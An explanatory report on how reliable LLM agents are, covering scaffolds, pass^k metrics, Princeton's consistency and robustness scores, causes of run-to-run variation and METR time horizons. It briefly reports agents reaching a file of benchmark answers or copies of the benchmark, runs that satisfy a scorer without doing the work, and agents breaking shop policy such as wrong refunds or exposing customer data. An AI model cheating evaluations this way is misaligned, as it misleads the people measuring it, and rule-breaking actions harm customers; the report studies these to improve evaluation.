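# The reliability of large language models that decide and act on their own

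## What does reliability mean for an AI system that acts?

The reliability of an AI system is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. The difference matters a great deal for agents, which are large language models that run in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write software, buy things and send email, often with nobody approving each step. Many of these agents can do the job, but the usual benchmark score doesn't measure whether the same agent will do it again tomorrow from the same instructions. *New Paper*, a summary of Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's research on agents, takes the four qualities above from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers decided decades ago that a good average was not enough.

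### From text to action

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software around the network picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. Because of the random picks, the same prompt can lead to different paragraphs. One different word early on can change the rest of the paragraph, because the network computes the probabilities for each later token from text that includes that word.

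A language model only outputs text, so no money moves when it writes "I have refunded your order." To act, it needs a scaffold, which some developers call an agent harness. This is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Each tool is a function that the scaffold can run, such as a database query or a payment. The scaffold includes a description of every tool in the model's input, and the model can request a tool by outputting its name and inputs in a fixed format. The scaffold then runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes most agents as little more than this loop. The loop ends when the model outputs a final reply or the scaffold reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

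In a system that acts on its own, the model decides what happens next. In what Anthropic calls a workflow, a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code. This makes workflows more predictable, but they are little use when nobody can list the steps beforehand, as in tracking down an unfamiliar software bug.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. One of Anthropic's coding agents made mistakes with relative file paths (paths that start from the current folder) after it left the folder where it started. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

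### A return request, step by step

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop to test customer-service agents. In one of their tasks a second language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If both are not possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. A successful run could go like this:

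1. The scaffold assembles the model's first input: the shop's written policy, the descriptions of the tools and Davis's opening message.
2. The model outputs a request to look up the customer. The scaffold runs the query and adds the customer record to the text.
3. The model requests the order. The record comes back with the water bottle at 54.04 dollars and the status "delivered".
4. The model requests the prices of other pet beds and chairs. The cheapest versions would save 41.64 dollars.
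5. The model outputs a message to Davis: the policy permits one change, the return is worth 54.04 dollars and the exchange 41.64. Davis picks the return and confirms it.
6. The model requests the return tool, filling in the order number, the item number and the credit card for the refund. The scaffold runs it, and the order's status becomes "return requested".
7. The result goes back into the model's input, the model outputs a closing message, and the loop ends.

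Only step 6 changes the shop's records. Yao and colleagues score a run by comparing the final database with the single correct outcome and checking that the agent's messages contained both amounts. The rest of the conversation can vary. Checking the database catches failures that aren't visible in the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but it has failed if the database holds no reservation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still pass after breaking the shop's policy, for example by making the return without waiting for Davis to confirm.

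### Why acting differs from answering

An agent's wrong action changes the situation that all its later steps start from, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it. Suppose the agent exchanges the pet bed and the chair as soon as it finds cheaper ones, before comparing the savings. The shop's rule now blocks the return. Even if every later step is correct, Davis will end up $12.40 short of the better deal.

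Developers can undo only some of this. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates an agent's context, the text accumulated in the model's input, from the state of the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but that doesn't unsend an email the agent sent in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have a complete record of that state, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An edit to a private file with a saved copy can meet all three conditions, but a message that gives Davis's address to another customer cannot, even with a backup. People can compensate for some other actions without reversing them, as when a shop repays a wrongful charge after the customer's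 rent payment has bounced. Even an exact restoration can do damage, because putting back the old version of a file erases whatever a colleague has added since.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare, at least by count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls. The figure is rough because Claude labelled the calls with a limited view of the systems around them. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, where saved versions make many mistakes easy to reverse. Reversibility is also hard to label. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a reversibility class for each of 536 tools, but when Sufi re-rated 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft. Nearly all the others moved towards "harder to undo".

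A person reading a model's answer may also notice that it is wrong. Some agents let a person check their actions in the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user to approve each action before it happens, so a bad proposal wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Without the approval step, the same proposal can delete a folder. Rabanser and colleagues use "augmentation" for tools whose output a person reviews and "automation" for agents that run unattended. They consider an occasional wrong variable name from a coding assistant merely annoying, but call reliability non-negotiable for unattended work.

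A product can shift from augmentation towards automation without any change to the model. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them are probably still watching. People oversaw customers' own agents less on harder work, with some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

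### Counting successes

The usual score for an agent is its success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the goal, averaged over tasks. Two other measures use repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from research on code generation, where tests can identify an attempt that works. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work like customer service, where every customer with the same routine request should get the same correct treatment.

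If an agent completes a given task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its pass^k on that task is *p*ᵏ and its pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks. Both measures equal the success rate at k = 1, but as k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises.

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8.

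| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | about 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | about 0.9997 |

A succeeds on the same eight tasks and fails on the same two every time they are repeated. For B, five successes in a row have probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and five failures in a row have probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003.

Which agent is better depends on the work. A's owner can find out which two tasks fail and give them to a person, but B's owner can't do this because any task may fail on any day. If the job is to write a program, and good tests can tell a working program from a broken one, B is far more useful, because five tries will almost certainly include a success. Retrying a refund is different because each attempt acts on the real account, and the next one starts from whatever state the last one left. Pass@k therefore overstates how well an agent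 performs when its failed attempts have lasting effects.

A and B are the two extremes. An agent with an 80% success rate and independent attempts can have any pass^5 from about 0.33 (B) to 0.80 (A). Anthropic's illustration, in which a 75% chance of success per attempt gives about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three attempts, describes an agent like B. Real agents tend to fall in between. In 2024 Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model since overtaken many times, on the shop tasks and measured a success rate of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. An agent with a 61% chance on every task would have had a pass^8 of 2%, and one that always passed or always failed a given task would have had 61%.

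A tester can't observe *p* directly, so they have to estimate pass^k from repeated runs. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the chance that k runs drawn at random from the *n* would all be successes. Six successes in eight runs give 15 all-successful pairs out of 28, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 0.54. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average. A tester who runs each task only once cannot estimate pass^2.

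Pass^k still treats all failures equally. An agent that fails to issue a refund gets the same score of zero as one that sends the money to the wrong card.

### Agents in December 2026

In this report, an unreliable agent may still be a capable one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports new measurements by the evaluation nonprofit METR. The best agents can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. With no public instructions available, the model worked out the controls from the code of two existing apps and wrote six playable games from a single prompt. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports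 that in October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention. That was up from 23% in March, though better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

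One suspected cause of such unevenness is weak grounding. Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about, and a model can output "delivered" without ever having had contact with a parcel. An embodied system learns or acts through sensors and movement in a physical or simulated environment, which might supply the connection that text lacks. A hybrid system combines a language model with separate components, such as a planner, a proof checker or fixed permission rules. The test by Yao and colleagues includes a few fixed rules of this kind. If the model requests a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and the payment does not go through. But their simulated airline's baggage allowances exist only in the written policy, so the agent, rather than the booking tool, has to work out how many bags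 the passenger must pay for.

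## Does an agent behave the same way twice?

An agent often gets different results when it repeats a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents and gave each the same tasks five times. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a set of research questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted the same GAIA question twice, about a quarter of the time it succeeded once and failed once. GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many of the questions correctly as the older GPT-5.2, but was about as inconsistent.

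### Four concerns from older engineering

Aircraft and reactor engineers have worried about repeatability for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Rabanser and colleagues call this concern consistency, and found three other concerns that recur across aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial process control. Robustness is stable performance when conditions get worse, which is why the FAA requires aircraft sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. Predictability means knowing in advance how the system is likely to fail, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of ways a reactor might fail. Safety is about how bad the failures are, and the FAA's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

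Classical reliability engineering defines reliability more simply, as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't apply this definition to agents because nobody can yet specify what counts as a failure or what conditions an agent will face. Engineers haven't agreed, for example, whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by a forbidden route. Nobody can list the requests an agent will receive, and the software and websites around it keep changing. The team's twelve metrics are a working substitute that testers can compute today.

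### Scoring consistency

The main metric, outcome consistency, uses only whether each run succeeds or fails. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Two hypothetical agents with the same 80% success rate can therefore score differently. Agent A, which always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, scores 1. Agent B, which has an 80% chance of solving each task, scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

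The score is easier to read as a chance of disagreement. Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is half of 1 − (2*p* − 1)². For B that is 0.32. Scores from five runs need a correction, because five runs agree by luck fairly often. B would succeed five times out of five on about a third of its tasks, so its measured score would average 0.49 instead of the true 0.36. Multiplying the measured disagreement rate by 5/4 removes this bias.

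An earlier preprint of the study had a mistake in its consistency formula, which the team describes in its online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Four readers noticed the mistake independently. The preprint's score was 1 minus the ratio of a sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of runs, to a variance that divides by the full number. With five runs, the ratio was 5/4 whenever the outcomes differed, so the score was negative and the software clipped it to 0. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored no better than one with a near-even split. The corrected formula gives that task 0.36, and the preprint's consistency scores are not comparable with the final ones.

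Two more metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. The first compares the mix of action types, and the second compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. If one run searches, opens a file and calculates, while another searches, calculates and opens the file, the mix is identical and scores 1. The order scores 0.33, because matching the three-action sequences takes two edits. A last metric measures how much cost, time and other resource use vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varying the actions can be useful in open-ended creative work, and suggest leaving out the mix and order metrics for such work.

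### Scoring the other three qualities

The team measures robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under a disturbance by its normal success rate, and caps the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

To measure predictability, the team has the model state its confidence that it succeeded, from 0 to 100, after each task. The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between that confidence (as a fraction) and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The team also reports the score's two components separately. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

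An agent's safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which it breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, so its safety score was 0.97.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the three scores are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.92, which average 0.81. The overall score excludes safety because averaging it in would give an excellent result to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

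### How the study worked

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An earlier audit by other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

The team set the temperature to zero where it could. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Six models, which the team classes as reasoning models, didn't offer this setting, so they ran with their providers' defaults.

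Three further sets of runs added disturbances. In the first, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task in five ways that imitate hurried typing, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The second changed the format of the data, such as by turning 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM. In the third, each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or server error. GPT-4o also read the records of the runs and judged which rules each agent had broken and how badly. The safety scores depend on these judgements, and Rabanser and colleagues leave human validation of the scores to future work.

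A bigger limit is that the team tested agents on only two benchmarks, which cover little of what companies use agents for, and used only one scaffold for each. Scaffolds are easy to get wrong. When the team audited its GAIA scaffold, it found that agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software import also made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail, which would have made the agents look more consistent, since failing a task five times out of five gives a consistency score of 1. The team fixed all of these problems before the final results, but other scaffolds, including widely used ones such as Claude Code, could still produce different results.

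### What changed from run to run

The GAIA scores for five of the models come from Princeton's *Benchmark* and Princeton's *Provider*, two further pages of the dashboard.

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 11% |
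| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 10% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. That fits OpenAI's two models but seems too pessimistic for Google's, whose disagreement rate on GAIA fell by about 40% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The trend is also flat partly because 12 of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 on robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score and has almost no room to rise. The dashboard has no models released after May 2026, so the strongest models of December are missing.

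An agent's consistency depends on the type of work as much as on the model. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. An airline agent has a short list of tools and a database that responds predictably, while an agent on the open web can begin with any search, and the first results affect where it looks next.

Agents also vary in the steps they take. Across both benchmarks, they chose a similar mix of actions from run to run but put them in a different order, which the team calls "what but not when". GPT-5.5, for instance, averages 0.79 for the mix and 0.67 for the order. Some of this gap is built into the metrics, because two runs can have the same mix without having the same order, but not the reverse.

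Inconsistency can be even more apparent over more attempts, as in tests of computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%, so it both succeeded and failed on about 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent in a three-run test, with a success rate of 70% and a pass^3 (the chance that all three attempts succeed) of 61%. An agent like B, with a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task, would have had a pass^3 of about 34%.

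### Broken tools and reworded requests

Tool faults did little damage in the Princeton study. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate, averaged over the two benchmarks. GPT-5.2 was an exception. It kept its full success rate on the airline tasks but only 62% of it on GAIA.

The Princeton test was milder than a fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An error would reach the agent only if all three retries failed, which happens in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) returned many of its simulated errors directly to the agents, and they coped less well. An agent with a simple loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Another, whose scaffold had the model review its own failures before trying again, recovered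 from 35 of 52. These are too few faults to show which design is better, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old. Still, the results suggest that the near-perfect Princeton scores depend partly on the hidden retries.

Rewording caused more trouble. The 15 Princeton agents kept between 76% and 96% of their success rate when the instructions changed in wording but not in meaning, so an agent that copes with a server error can still fail because a customer phrases a request differently. Most of the leading models did about as well on the airline tasks after rewording, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading a request does less harm where only a few sequences of tool calls are possible. On the web, a slightly different reading can lead to a very different search.

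Gupta found a similar drop on 20 simulated office, travel, support and shopping tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed in 5 of 160 episodes with the original wording and in 19 of 160 with the strongest changes. But those changes included irrelevant details and mid-task corrections by the user, which also make a task harder. Gupta also ran each setting only twice.

### Confidence and rule-breaking

Calibration has improved a lot. Earlier models often reported high confidence on tasks they had just failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, is much closer to their actual success rates. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks, but it started so low that most models' confidence there is still almost useless for identifying which tasks succeeded. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated, and in some of the newest models it has worsened. An agent can therefore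 correctly estimate that it succeeds about 80% of the time without being able to tell which tasks it failed.

Violations have become rarer. The weakest of the 15 agents broke a rule in about a third of its tasks and the best in about 1%, averaged over the two benchmarks. The most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations, such as exposing another customer's data, were rare in the newest models, but 26 tasks are far too few to estimate how rare. If an agent commits a serious violation once in a thousand conversations, five runs of 26 tasks will probably not include one.

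### Where the variation comes from

The random choice of tokens is the obvious reason an agent can behave differently when it repeats a task. One different token might change a search query, so the next input contains different search results and the two runs diverge.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully remove the randomness, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token. A provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The difference is usually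 harmless, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks.

Engineers can remove this effect with batch-invariant inference, which keeps the arithmetic the same whatever else the server is doing. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined it with a temperature of zero on three smaller models. Two became more reliable, with pass^3 rising from 12.5% to 18% for OpenCUA and from about 15% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5. For a model from the Qwen family, it fell from 22% to 17%. Always taking the most probable token makes an agent repeat its behavior, which can include repeating a mistake.

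Even then, all three models succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. If the model's arithmetic is identical each time, the runs can differ only if the input does, so something on the simulated desktop must have varied. Such small differences do matter. When the researchers also made cosmetic changes to the desktop that had no bearing on the task, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5 had a smaller drop that could be chance, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed. The Princeton study also has variation from outside the agent, because websites change between runs and the simulated customer in the airline tasks may phrase its replies differently each time.

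An agent's behavior varies more from run to run when its instructions are vague. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 short tasks, at a temperature of 1. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Two runs of the same task usually called the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87 out of 1), but the details they filled in, such as search terms or dates, varied more (0.69). The similarity of these details was 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, compared with 0.72 on clear ones.

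Yagubyan concludes that developers should make instructions clearer before switching models. The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks, because the effect sizes for vague instructions and model choice are on different scales. On a common scale, each explains roughly 8% of the variation in the details, although only the effect of vagueness is statistically clear.

In the same study, 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. Yagubyan recommends checking those steps against a reference run as a low-overhead alarm. That may work for short jobs. But even the hard tasks needed only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps were most of the work, and the 60% figure doesn't show where a 100-step run would go wrong.

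Many of the differences were in details that had no clear link with failure, since a search for "alice" finds the same contact as one for "Alice". But where the sequence of tools was most repeatable, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% for the rest. Some of that gap arises because Yagubyan's scoring marks a run wrong if it skips a required tool, and skipping a tool also makes the sequence less repeatable.

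The best evidence that clearer instructions help comes from the desktop tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what the automatic checker would look for, without giving away the solution. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% and Claude's from 61% to 67%. The agents also succeeded more often on average, so the gain was in capability as well as consistency. Kimi 2.5 gained mostly in capability, with its success rate rising from 51% to 56% but its pass^3 only from 36% to 38%. Real users can't copy the method directly, since they have no checker script to consult and may not know what they left out. The researchers also tried a simulated user who explained what was wrong after a failed attempt and let the agent retry up to five times. That raised pass^3 to between 63% and 71% for all three models. Telling the agent only that it had failed helped less.

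### Is reliability just capability?

A sceptic could say that reliability doesn't need its own metrics. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and if it always reports 100% confidence, it is also perfectly calibrated. On this view, unreliable agents just aren't good enough yet, so developers should work on raising the success rate, and reliability will improve as a result.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this argument in an appendix. They agree that it holds at 100% accuracy, but point out that agents are far from that on realistic work. They expect this to remain true because researchers keep building harder benchmarks. They argue that two agents with the same success rate below 100% can still fail as differently as A and B do.

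For an agent with an average success rate of *a*, outcome consistency must lie between (2*a* − 1)² and 1. At 80% it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, the range between B and A. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. So the sceptic is nearly right about an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, but wrong about one that succeeds 80% of the time. Most of the agents in the Princeton study have success rates that allow a wide range of consistency. Two of them had similar success rates on GAIA, 31% and 33%, but two runs disagreed 17% of the time for the first and 26% for the second.

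Rabanser and colleagues describe all four qualities as independent of raw capability, but this is doubtful for predictability. If an agent always reports 90% confidence, its predictability score is 0.43 with a success rate of 30% and 0.83 with a success rate of 80%, although in both cases its confidence is useless for telling successes from failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this on the airline tasks, with a success rate of 81%, discrimination of 0.52 and a predictability score of 0.82. Some of the apparent progress in predictability is therefore progress in capability, and discrimination is the better measure.

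An agent can score high on consistency by failing the same questions every time. The least capable agent on GAIA answers 13% of the questions correctly and scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answers 79% correctly. Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts, doesn't have this flaw because it can't exceed the success rate, so the weaker agent's pass^5 is at most 13%.

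## Why do small error rates matter more on long tasks?

An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will complete it five times in a row only about a third of the time. Probabilities multiply in the same way across the steps of a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the agent completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

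| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized this argument in lectures in 2023, applying it to tokens. If every token has a small probability *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign of the models could fix this.

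By the same formula, an agent with accuracy *p* on each step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and argues that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

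### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error, none of which is quite true of real agents.

Differences in difficulty can raise or lower an agent's chance of finishing a long task, even if its average accuracy per step stays the same. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete about 37% of its 100-step tasks. If it instead got every step right on half its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, it would complete about 57%, because it would always finish the easier half. Uneven difficulty within a task has the opposite effect. If one step had a 50% chance of success and the other 99 were slightly easier, keeping the average at 99%, the agent would complete about 30% of its tasks.

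Errors cause fewer failed runs when they cluster than when they are spread out. At a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step run has one error on average. If the errors come in groups of ten in the same run, only a tenth of the runs contain any, and the other 90% succeed.

Recovering from errors can matter even more. A coding agent that runs its tests can find and fix a bug it wrote 50 steps earlier. If it repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. LeCun's version leaves out recovery, although a model can write a wrong line of reasoning and then correct it a few lines later. Some errors can't be repaired, such as the premature exchange in the simulated shop, which permanently blocks the better return.

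### How METR measures a time horizon

To test this argument on real agents, researchers need a measure of task length. Counting steps is awkward because two agents can divide the same job differently. METR instead measures how long the task takes a person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this choice by observing that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

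An agent's time horizon is METR's estimate of the task length at which the agent succeeds at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR measures task length by how long the work takes people, so the time horizon isn't how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for the chance of success *S* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

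*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *S* to 0.8 gives (*t*/*h*)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β). METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so the 80% figure depends partly on how the agent did on much longer tasks.

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Each has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. The task times come from people who start with little background, like new hires, so someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task in much less than two hours.

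METR publishes no 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If 2% of tasks had scoring programs that rejected correct answers, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% ones, but the growth rate alone isn't enough to work out how long they are today.

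### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided it hasn't failed already. Its chance of success then halves with every additional *h* minutes:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

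If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its risk of failure compounds over minutes as it does over steps. An agent with a 1% chance of failing per minute has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* has a probability *S* of completing a task of length *t* = *h* × log₂(1/*S*), which is 0.32*h* for 80% success and 0.0145*h* for 99%. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would therefore reach 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

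METR's published figures from 2025, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected when GPT-5 came out, don't fit this well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from METR | 80% horizon with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |

METR's 80% horizons are about a fifth of its 50% horizons, instead of the third that exponential decay would give. In METR's logistic formula, where β sets the steepness of the curve, GPT-5's two horizons correspond to a β of about 0.81 and o3's to about 0.91, while a ratio of 0.32 would need a β of about 1.22. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) notes that METR's curve isn't tied to exponential decay but needs an extra number for each model.

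The choice between a constant hazard and METR's curve matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than a model's 50% horizon. On tasks four times as long as that horizon, GPT-5 would succeed 6% of the time with a constant hazard and 24% of the time on METR's curve. Its 99% horizon would be two minutes with a constant hazard and about 30 seconds on METR's curve. Both estimates of the 99% horizon are extrapolations, because METR considers success rates that high too hard to test.

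### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

A flatter curve could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task, but differences between tasks would produce the same shape. Ord adopted the first explanation in 2026 and gave up the assumption that the hazard is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't support that conclusion, because either explanation would fit it.

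Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its success rate would be 62% on 20-minute tasks, 52% on 40-minute tasks and 49% on 60-minute tasks. The risk of failure is constant within each kind of task, but the overall risk appears to fall sharply after the first 20 minutes because the longer tasks that succeed are mostly the easy kind. Zhao proves that constant risks can always produce this pattern when β is at most 1, meaning that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 and o3 both meet that condition, so their underlying risk could be falling, constant or even rising.

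Tasks of the same length differ a lot in how reliably a model completes them. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, across METR's data, all runs of a task by the same model had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If length alone determined the chance of success on each run, the figure would be about 60%.

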